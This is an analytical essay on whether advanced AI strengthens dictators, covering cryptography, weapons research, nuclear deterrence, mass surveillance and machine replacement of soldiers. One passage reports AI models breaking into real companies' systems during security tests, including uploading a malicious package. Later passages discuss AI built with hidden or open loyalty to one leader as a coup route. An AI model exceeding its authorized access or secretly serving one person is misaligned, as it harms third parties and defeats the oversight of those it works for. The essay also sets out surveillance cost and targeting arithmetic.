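AI also made an old attack easier. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that engineers using AI agents twice broke the public record for factoring the large numbers behind RSA, a widely used encryption method. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, and by 19 September it was 896. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the new record, said that many organisations with many graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

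The largest intelligence agencies probably knew this already. Cryptographers had argued since 2015 that a rich state could afford to break some keys of that length, and these agencies employ hundreds of mathematicians and build their own machines. AI saves them money and time on a task like this. It gives a new ability to a smaller state, which had neither the mathematicians nor the software.

Findings that the labs have kept secret may matter more. The New York Times reported in December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced no pause but said that they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency asked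 because the results were new to it or because it already knew some of them and didn't want others to find out.

AI can also weaken intelligence agencies. An agency can exploit a secret flaw in a rival's software only until someone repairs it. If AI lets the rival's engineers find and repair most of their software's flaws, the agency could lose most of the ones it relies on.

The test incidents of 2026 are evidence about a different question, whether an attack still needs skilled people to direct it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that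 their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Nobody had ordered these break-ins, so the models did not need an expert to guide them to each target. But companies caught up in a test by accident may have been much easier to enter than a military network. States have also been breaking into computer systems for years. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and the United States and Israel damaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet program before 2010. AI can help a state that already has skilled hackers attack more targets at once, and could let a ruler without them skip the years it takes to train them.

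### A century of weapons research in ten years

The boldest claim about AI and weapons is that AI could speed up the invention of new ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that speed, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

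Their argument rests on how fast research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the effective computing power behind the best models has been growing more than 30-fold a year, once better algorithms are included. They then use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the existing level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68 per cent, partly because some duplicate one another's work. They set β at 2.4, so discoveries get much harder as the easy ones run out. Even so, a 600-fold increase in research effort over a decade would be enough for a century of progress. Their conservative forecast is a ten-million-fold increase in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

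Weapons research needs laboratories, test ranges and materials as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by treating physical work as 30 per cent of research. If the amount of physical work stays the same, a sudden tenfold speed-up needs about 80 times as much thinking instead of 22 times. They also expect AI to plan better experiments and replace some of them with simulations.

One of their footnotes gives a less favourable version of the model. If research eventually consists mostly of waiting for experiments that must be done in sequence, ten million times the effort raises the growth rate only a little more than tenfold. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear" on this assumption, especially because the calculation doesn't account for discoveries getting harder. Weapons research is probably closer to this version than mathematics is. The progress in cryptography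 fits their expectation that AI will speed up fields unevenly, with the biggest gains where researchers can work by reasoning alone.

A state that has a weapon design also has to manufacture the weapons in quantity. About nine-tenths of Manhattan Project spending went on building factories and producing nuclear material, and the project employed some 130,000 people at its peak. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and infer that somebody might build them quickly and in secret. But the drones would be harder to make than to store. A factory that made a million a day would need more than 27 years to make ten billion.

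They reply that robots could build more factories, which would make more robots, until industrial output doubled every few years or even months. That would remove the limit on production, and a ruler who controlled such an industry could outbuild every other country. This argument depends on robots that can do nearly all skilled physical work, so the forecast for weapons is no more reliable than the forecast for robots.

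AI does not yet speed up research on this scale. Anthropic tests whether its models can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it lists weapons development as an example of such work. In September 2026 it found that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that level, because AI had not lastingly doubled the speed of the company's own progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. This evidence concerns AI research rather than missile development, and the best models have improved since.

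### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

A dictator with better weapons than everyone else would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have done little to help rulers coerce their neighbours, but they let any state that has them punish an invader. A ruler who could escape that punishment might be able to dominate the world.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five problems, one of which is that AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". They imagine a system so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computers that its first cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. They argue that governments should prepare for this possibility, but they do not forecast that it will happen.

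Escaping nuclear retaliation would be harder. The attacker would have to find and destroy the opponent's weapons before launch, cut the links between its leaders and its forces, or shoot down the missiles in flight. AI might help with each, for instance by searching satellite images for mobile launchers or detecting submarines amid ocean noise. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a truly effective missile defence would let a state strike first without fear of retaliation, and that a rival that expected such a defence might attack before it was ready.

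In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even very capable AI would struggle to make a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker. AI can't analyze a signal that no sensor has picked up, and the ocean hides submarines well. Opponents can also use decoys, more launchers or separate lines of communication.

The arithmetic favours the defender too. Suppose an opponent has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker can destroy each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

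0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To be 95 per cent sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each one. A single missile that gets through could destroy the ruler's capital.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each launcher would survive or fail independently of the others. An attack on the opponent's command network might stop all 100 launchers together, which makes the network a more tempting target than the launchers. The Soviet Union prepared for this danger in the 1980s by building Perimeter, a system meant to pass on launch orders even if an attack had killed the leadership. An attacker could not be sure it had found every such backup, and could not rehearse the attack on the real network without alerting its owner.

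Deterrence between the largest nuclear powers therefore looks hard to break, even with a long lead in AI. Smaller arsenals are more vulnerable. North Korea probably has several dozen warheads and no submarine force comparable to Russia's, so if the United States got better at tracking its weapons, Kim Jong Un could be less safe than he is now. In that case, AI would reduce a dictator's power even if he adopted none of it himself. But a ruler who fears losing his weapons in a first strike has a reason to use them early, which is a danger to everyone else.

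### How long a lead would last

A ruler who got a decisive system first would also have to use it before others caught up. In late 2026, that lead would be short. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Any government with enough chips can run an open-weight model, whatever its relations with the United States or China.

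These figures understate the lead of whoever controls a leading laboratory, because the companies have stronger models that they have not released. The lead would also grow if the makers of open models stopped publishing them. And a lead of the same length would matter more if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of research. If a century of progress took a decade, six months would bring as much change as five years do now.

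A lead might even widen. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an invented curve in which an economy's size at time t is e raised to the power t², so its growth rate keeps rising. If two countries follow this curve one unit of time apart, the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the other's when the trailing country is at t = 1, and about 150 times as large when it is at t = 2. If AI does speed up the research that improves AI, the leaders' advantage of a few months may not remain a small difference in power.

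The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, which still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. The early American arsenal was small, and President Truman was not a dictator seeking world rule. Still, the case illustrates that to conquer a rival, a ruler with a huge technical advantage has to turn it into enough usable weapons and be willing to start a war.

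### Strong states, weak states and private groups

AI adds most to strong states' power in contests with each other, where both sides already have experts and a small advantage can decide who can read the other's messages. It adds much less to their power to kill their own citizens. The rulers of China and Russia, for example, already have far more weapons than they could use at home.

Weaker dictators often have money but lack skilled people to hire. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied why Libya's nuclear programme achieved so little. Muammar Gaddafi's government bought equipment and designs from a Pakistani network, but much of the equipment was still in its crates when he gave up the programme. Gaddafi had weakened the institutions that might have trained and managed competent engineers, partly because he saw strong institutions as a threat.

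Advanced AI could supply some of the knowledge that Gaddafi's engineers lacked, but Libya would still have needed parts from abroad. In October 2003, the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge components to Tripoli. AI could help a ruler like Gaddafi a great deal with computer attacks, which need few imported parts, and less with nuclear weapons, because foreign governments watch the materials.

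Private groups start with the least destructive capability. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give lone attackers mainly information and help with problems, while their lack of laboratory skill still holds them back. Organised groups can do more because they pool skills and equipment. An insider at a legitimate laboratory is a separate danger, since he may already have the materials and permission to use them.

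AI may increase these groups' power by a larger proportion than any government's, but the new power would mostly be destructive. A group that released a disease or shut down a country's banks would still have no police to enforce its orders. The leaders of an AI company are an exception if they alone control a system that can do the work of supporters as well as weapons designers.

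## Does AI let a regime watch its subjects better than a secret police could?

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, probably came closer than any other secret police to watching a whole population by hand. In 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files after the regime fell. With a population of 16 million, the country had one employee or collaborator for every 57 people. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) cites a historian's estimate that 620,000 people worked undercover for the Stasi at some point, about 12,000 of them West Germans.

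Even so, the Stasi had too few people to listen to calls. In the early 1980s, its telephone-tapping department took on so much work against the West that it lacked the staff and equipment to carry out its domestic orders, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents. In 1983 the Stasi gave the western work to another department and restricted the telephone-tapping department to landline calls inside East Germany.

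The Stasi also failed to foresee the revolution that ended it. In June 1989 it counted about 2,500 people in opposition groups and considered about 60 of them hard core. On 31 August its head, Erich Mielke, asked his officers whether an uprising like the one of June 1953 was about to break out, and a colonel assured him it was not. The mass march through Leipzig took place less than six weeks later. The Stasi knew its dissidents well, and its officers had reported widespread anger about shortages and travel restrictions. But most of the marchers had never belonged to an opposition group, and the Stasi could not tell from its files when they would lose their fear.

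### The price of listening

AI could have ended the Stasi's shortage of listeners. Suppose that each of East Germany's 16 million people had made half an hour of telephone calls a day. (The real figure was far lower, since most households had no telephone.) The Stasi would have needed a million people listening for eight hours a day to hear all 8 million hours of calls. Its 91,015 employees could have covered about 9 per cent of them if they had all done nothing but listen.

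Software could do this work at a price most governments could afford. Suppose that transcribing an hour of speech costs 10 cents, and that a small language model costs 10 cents for every million tokens it reads. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which models process text.) Companies offered prices like these in 2025. An hour of talk contains about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, so the daily costs would be

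transcription: 8,000,000 × $0.10 = $800,000

reading: 8,000,000 × 12,000 × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $9,600

The total is about $296 million a year, or $18.50 for each person in the country. A million human listeners earning $20,000 a year would cost $20 billion. A model 30 times as expensive would raise the software bill only to about $400 million, because most of the money goes to transcription. Covering China's 1.4 billion people with the cheaper model would cost roughly $26 billion a year.

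Joshi and Feldstein (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the falling cost of running advanced models is putting AI surveillance within reach of poorer governments. The average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they think AI was a big factor. The scores can't establish that, because they also count disinformation and internet shutdowns, and shutdowns don't require AI.

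The calculation also leaves out communication the state can't tap. Many people now use encrypted messaging apps, so a regime has to ban the apps or hack the phones. Software also can't hear a conversation in a kitchen that has no microphone, whereas a Stasi informer might have been sitting at the table.

AI might be able to replace informers online. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up posting histories over months, win people's trust and enter the private chat groups where activists plan protests. Ball argues that existing models could do all of this.

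### From collecting to understanding

AI that can understand conversations matters most to a state that already has recordings it cannot use. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, explains this with the example of a private detective, who can put someone under surveillance and report where they went, whom they met and what they bought, or spy on them and report what they said. Phones, bank cards and cameras made it easy to produce the first kind of report about everybody. The second kind still took a lot of labor, because somebody had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

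Investigators could already use computers to search location records without starting from a suspect. Schneier gives the example of searching for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, turned off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which may indicate a secret meeting. Language models make similar searches possible for speech. An investigator could ask who has discussed a planned protest in the past month, or whether anyone told a particular man to do what he did. To map an unknown organisation, the software could search for one person giving similar instructions to several others, then trace those instructions as they are passed on. The state can store the recordings, so it could run these searches years after the conversations.

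Ball, who helped report Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency for the *Guardian*, says the agency used to collect far more data than it could analyse. It had spent billions of dollars on collection, but when Congress asked for successes, it could cite only a case involving an $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, a Somali armed group. He thinks language models have removed that limit on analysis.

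They have probably removed much of it, but the agency's results may have been poor because very few terrorists were discussing their plans on American telephones. In that case, better analysis would have found little more. A dictator looking for critics has an easier job than an agency looking for terrorists, because far more people complain about the government than plan attacks.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

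The best evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 to government contracts with companies that make facial-recognition AI. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

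Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather on a given day but which police can't control. They used records of thunder, rain and poor visibility to predict when unrest was likely in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

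For each standard deviation of additional police AI, the effect of good protest weather on unrest fell by about a quarter. Where police had bought AI and high-resolution cameras together, it fell by about half. If good weather would normally bring eight extra incidents, it would bring about six where police had more AI and four where they had more of both. Cameras without AI had no such effect, which suggests that recognising people mattered more than filming them.

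The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from almost zero to about half. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, and a police force that bought a lot of AI may also have had better officers or harsher methods. Beraja and colleagues found no similar effect for AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so a general taste for new technology does not explain the result. A change in police tactics that came with the software is harder to rule out.

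Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is some of the best evidence that AI replaces part of a secret police force's labour. But Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is the main source of China's political stability. The data end before November 2022, when protests broke out in many Chinese cities at once, and a system that discourages the usual local protests might do much less against a national one.

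The purchases helped AI companies too. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, and it became about three times as likely to start exporting. A dictator in a country with no AI industry may therefore be able to buy tools that Chinese police forces paid to develop.

### Xinjiang and the use of simple rules

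From about 2017, the Chinese government detained perhaps a million people or more in camps in Xinjiang, in the north-west of the country. Most were Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database that combined information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' reports. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how the platform also took in medical records, electricity use and sales of second-hand cars. Officials could record that someone had given money to a mosque or preached without permission.

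Some of the cameras that fed the platform used software designed to pick out Uyghur faces, but investigators found that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined whom the police detained. According to Chinese government documents leaked in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

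Sania and colleagues compared the platform with five other systems, including American number-plate cameras, British police vans with face recognition and the Israeli army's target-finding program Lavender. They concluded that a system can support authoritarian practices without a highly capable model. It mattered more that states joined up databases collected for other purposes, and that nobody enforced the safeguards. In Moscow, for example, the authorities introduced Sfera as a way for metro passengers to pay with their faces. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Some past protesters said the police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

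This supports the sceptics in one respect, since a dictator can build an oppressive surveillance system without advanced AI. But Sania and colleagues chose systems that were already in use, so their comparison cannot show how much a more capable model would add. Xinjiang's government also had a great deal of human help, hiring tens of thousands of police officers and sending more than a million officials to stay in people's homes. Simple rules were good enough partly because the government was willing to detain people on very weak evidence.

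### False alarms and China's health codes

Most governments can't treat so many of their people this way, so they need to know whom to single out. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that no AI system can reliably identify those people. Any system that predicts who is dangerous gives people a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. If the threshold is low, police arrest many innocent people and anger their families and friends, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

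During the Covid-19 pandemic, China used a health code app that gave each person a green, yellow or red code. A red code could stop someone from travelling, entering a shop or leaving home. Some people had to quarantine because the system had their location wrong, and they had no workable way to appeal. In June 2022, officials in Henan province turned codes red for bank customers who were planning to travel there and demand their frozen savings.

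Anastasopoulos and Lian think such grievances built up and contributed to the protests of November 2022, when people held up blank sheets of paper to avoid writing anything censors could ban. On 7 December the government dropped many Covid restrictions, though it also detained some protesters. The two researchers call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until the anger becomes dangerous, then suddenly relaxes control.

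The health code shows how an automated system can cause anger, but it is weaker evidence about prediction. Officials in Henan knew exactly which customers they wanted to keep away, and the scandal was over the misuse of a health measure. The November protesters were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, which people would have hated even if every code had been accurate. By then, a more infectious variant of the virus was also making the policy harder to sustain.

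The statistical part of the argument is stronger. Suppose a country has a million people, of whom 100 are real threats to the regime, and a test is 99 per cent accurate, meaning that it flags 99 per cent of the threats and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 of the 100 threats, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people, who are false positives. Only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is a threat, because there are so many more innocent people to make mistakes about.

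### Can better AI reduce the false alarms?

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. They are right that some errors will always remain, but the number can change greatly. Suppose the police give everyone who was flagged a second test, also 99 per cent accurate, whose errors are independent of the first's, and then give a third to those still flagged.

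| Number of tests | Threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | about 50% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | about 99% |

Secret police have always used investigations as further tests of this kind. If a Stasi officer had needed a day to investigate each of the 10,098 people the first test flagged, the work would have taken 40 officers a year. A language model could read all those people's messages in a night. This could be one of AI's largest contributions to surveillance, because it makes a second check take little more effort than the first.

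But the improvement depends on the tests making different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 innocent people share a habit that makes every test flag them, such as going to a café where dissidents also meet. After three tests, about 1,001 innocent people are still on the list with 97 threats, so only 9 per cent of those flagged are threats, and a fourth test would barely help. Tests based on location data and on private messages are likely to go wrong for different reasons, but three models trained on the same police files will probably make many of the same mistakes.

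Real opponents can also fool all the tests at once. If 30 of the 100 leave their phones at home and speak only in person, no test that relies on phones will find them. Anastasopoulos and Lian stress that people learn which signals the police look for and stop sending them. But evasion can itself be a signal. Police in Xinjiang were suspicious of anyone who stopped using a smartphone, so they must also have suspected people whose phones had broken.

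A regime may not mind punishing the innocent. Stalin's secret police shot people to fill quotas, and officials in Xinjiang sent to camps most of the people the platform flagged in one week. Even a bad test can frighten people into obedience. In the example with one test, an obedient person has a 1 per cent chance of being flagged and a plotter 99 per cent, so plotting is still far more dangerous than obeying.

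Repeated tests weaken that incentive. If the regime scans everyone once a month and makes fresh mistakes each time, the chance that an obedient person gets through the year without being flagged is

0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

More than a tenth of the innocent population would be flagged within a year. If a ruler arrested them all, soon no one would have reason to feel safe. False positives therefore limit a regime that depends on public support or scans people often, but they limit one that targets a despised minority much less. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people the police already know, such as the activist Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow's metro cameras helped police to identify after he protested alone in 2019.

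### What frightened people do not say

A regime can also find 100 dissidents without knowing how many other people agree with them, as the Stasi discovered. People who fear punishment often pretend to support the government, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that this pretence damages the AI a regime uses for control, because AI learns from what people write, and under heavy repression they don't write what they think. The more a regime represses people, the less its AI can learn about them. In an earlier version of the paper, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

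*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested the idea on censorship. He scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a program that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive posts. AI became less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression before. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when censors needed it most and people suddenly wrote things they had kept to themselves.

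More posts from Weibo hardly improved the accuracy, since they came from the same cautious people. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government did not censor, improved it significantly. A dictatorship's censors may therefore benefit from free speech abroad. Yang and a co-author warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that a dictatorship's censored text and propaganda can in turn affect the output of AI built in democracies.

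Foreign data only partly solves this problem, because posts written freely abroad may not resemble the hints that people use at home. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the exiled Hong Kong activist Nathan Law points out that users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones.

Large language models may have reduced this problem since Yang's experiment. They learn from vast amounts of text from many countries, so they may understand a political joke that has never appeared on Weibo. However, China requires companies to censor the models they offer. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that a model trained to avoid politics may be worse at recognising it. Her colleague Jennifer Pan described asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall. When the conversation touched on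 Mao Zedong, the whole chat disappeared, including the ticket information. A security service could presumably get a version without these restrictions, so they hinder ordinary users more than the police.

Listening to private conversations could give a ruler more honest information than public posts do, but only while people think nobody is listening. Once they know, they will be as careful on the telephone as they are on Weibo. A regime should therefore keep its listening secret if it wants to learn what people think, but publicize it if it wants to frighten them. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the use of surveillance to frighten people as a bluff, because people who believe that AI sees everything will censor themselves even where nobody is watching. They argue that the bluff fails once people see the system make obvious mistakes.

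A ruler can also survive without knowing what people think. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) questions the old idea that repression makes a dictator less secure by hiding discontent. It points out that a very repressive regime also hides the ruler's popularity from the opposition. If everyone in a town hates the government but thinks the neighbours support it, few of them will risk a protest. The ruler is in danger once they learn that their neighbours hate it too, and by then it may be too late for software to warn him.

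### Rulers misled by their own systems

The historian Yuval Noah Harari expected AI to help dictators understand their countries better than democracies do. He argued in 2018 that the wish to gather all information in one place had been a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships but might become "their decisive advantage". Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace countered in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that authoritarian data is bad for political reasons that AI does not remove. If an official's promotion depends on a number, he has a reason to falsify it, and a model trained on false numbers will give false answers. For example, a computer given the invented harvest figures of Mao's China would have predicted plenty of grain.

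AI could also add its own errors. Suppose a model sends extra police to one district because it had the most arrests last year. The extra police make more arrests there, which seems to confirm that they were needed, so the model sends even more. In a democracy, journalists, courts or opposition politicians may notice the loop and complain. Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect such errors to last longer and do more damage in a dictatorship, where few people dare to criticise the system.

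Two of the systems that Sania and colleagues studied fit this prediction. When Amsterdam tested software for detecting welfare fraud, developers found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than others, and city officials dropped it after several audits. In Xinjiang, the government has not published any results from its trials of the platform, which has continued to expand. Two cases can't prove a general rule, and the other systems in democracies mostly grew as well. Farrell concedes that the article in *Foreign Affairs* argued for a plausible claim but did not prove it.

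Some uses of AI avoid the problem the three of them describe. With a model that reads citizens' messages directly, a ruler doesn't need local officials to report what people are saying, and Roberts thinks machines could make rulers less reliant on human watchers with interests of their own. A ruler could also use machines to watch the officials. But citizens can mislead a model too. And being badly informed may not matter much to a ruler who can still put down any protest that surprises him. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 despite decades of unreliable reports from below.

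### Activists use AI too

The people a regime watches are also getting better tools. The Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents, spent several years mainly studying how dictators use AI. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), the foundation's Alex Gladstein explains why it changed course in early 2026. A free program called OpenClaw had let anyone run a personal agent, an AI assistant that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so the foundation set up an "Agent Camp" to teach activists to use them. Gladstein writes that activists used to need weeks or months and at least $10,000 to plan a project or build a complex product, and can now do it in a few hours or less for $100 or less.

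That is a large gain for a group with three members and no money, which could now translate its reports, build a website and analyse leaked accounts without hiring anyone. But Gladstein is describing a programme that his own foundation runs and promotes, and cheaper work is not the same as political success. Joshi and Feldstein offer cases that are more impressive politically, though none of the movements they describe clearly needed AI to win. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters used smartphones and social media to organise against corruption and forced their leaders from office. In Hungary, the exposure of corruption helped voters to remove a powerful incumbent.

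Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that AI brings pressures and opportunities to every kind of regime and does not simply favour autocracies. Pan similarly argues that, in surveillance, AI helps a government sort through information but also produces far more of it to sort. Activists could exploit this by filling the network with harmless messages that look suspicious. At the prices in the telephone example, though, a government could read ten million decoy messages of 100 tokens each for about $100, so the activists would need decoys good enough to waste human investigators' time.

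Regimes still have more money and more computers, as Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge. They can also seize equipment. Activists who use an online chatbot send their plans to a company's servers, where a government may be able to demand them. Gladstein reports that by May 2026 a chatbot could run entirely on an iPhone, which avoids that danger. But this does not protect a dissident whose phone the police take and unlock. A personal agent works best when it knows its owner's contacts, messages and plans, which a Stasi officer might have needed months to compile.

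## Could machines take the place of soldiers and police?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in April 2025 that advanced AI could free rulers from the need for human enforcers. Their report is about coups, though they think that a ruler already in power could use many of the same means. Their main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who wants to take or keep power needs other people to enforce his orders.
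2. Those people sometimes refuse, and the fear of refusal restrains him.
3. Advanced AI could do their work, including the physical work of soldiers.
4. Its makers or owners could build it to obey one person.
5. One person could therefore seize a country, or go on ruling it, without human supporters.

Forethought applies this argument to democracies as well as dictatorships. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An army of machines would have no such loyalty unless somebody built it in.

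The machines would not have to replace a whole army. According to figures that Forethought quotes, 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene.

### Three risk factors

Forethought describes three features of advanced AI that would make coups more likely, one of which is open loyalty to a leader. If a government replaced its soldiers with machines that put the president's orders above the law, the president would have an army that never refused him. This would help a head of state most, since he already commands the army and can present the machines' obedience as ordinary military discipline.

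On AXRP, Davidson imagines a US president insisting, during tensions with China, that military robots obey the commander-in-chief just as drones always have. Davidson thinks this would defeat the purpose of the Constitution, which was meant to limit the president's control of the army, but he is not confident that the text forbids it. A general could similarly gain power from machines that obeyed whichever officer commanded them.

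An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. This would mainly help the head of an AI company, who has no lawful claim to command an army.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, when only a few people can use the strongest systems for strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattack. The head of an AI company would have this access first, and a president or a general could demand it on grounds of national security. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. A plotter with brilliant advice would still need to get loyal machines into the army or build his own force. This route also depends on a long lead over other developers, and in late 2026 the leading companies' public models are only months ahead of their closest rivals.

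A head of state therefore has the easiest path, because he needs little more than open loyalty, while a company head needs a technical advantage that nobody notices or can match.

### Seeing and enforcing

The first premise is well supported for today's regimes. Lian calls the gap between surveillance and punishment the "last-mile problem" of authoritarian AI, because a regime's henchmen can still shirk, disobey or change sides.

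A simple example shows how much this gap matters. Suppose a police force spends three days identifying each suspect and one day arresting and questioning him. If software identified suspects instantly, the same officers could handle four times as many cases:

4 days ÷ 1 day = 4

Better software would not raise this figure, because the officers would already be spending all their time on arrests. If the regime wanted to handle ten times as many cases, it would need two and a half times as many officers, and each new recruit is another person who might refuse.

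A government can impose some punishments without sending an officer. It can block a bank card or cancel a train ticket from a computer, and China's health codes could keep people at home. But such penalties work best on people who believe an officer will come if they ignore the penalty. Many Iranian women ignored the text messages telling them to cover their hair.

A regime can also use AI to watch the officers. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, treats closer monitoring of subordinates as an alternative to replacing them. Monitoring could discourage laziness and bribery, but it would do less to stop a mutiny, since a ruler who learns that half his police have refused an order still needs someone to punish them.

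### Soldiers who did not want to obey

The second premise, that enforcers sometimes refuse orders, is true but easy to exaggerate, as the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 showed. A recent case from South Korea is closer to what Forethought has in mind, because it involved an elected president with a lawful claim to command.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and within about three hours 190 of them had voted to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not done so. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that the assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried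 out their duties half-heartedly.

Few of those soldiers openly mutinied. They moved slowly, waited for clearer orders and avoided hurting people, and the delay of a few hours decided the outcome. Machines built to obey the president would probably not have held back. Yoon would still have faced an angry public and a hostile legislature the next morning, so the case is better evidence that machines could help a coup begin than that they could make it last.

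### What machines could do by late 2026

The war in Ukraine is the largest trial of unmanned weapons so far, and a great many people have been needed to operate them. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. A drone crew typically has a pilot, a second person who navigates or flies a relay drone, and a third who prepares the explosives. Ukraine used 117 drones to attack Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said each had its own operator.

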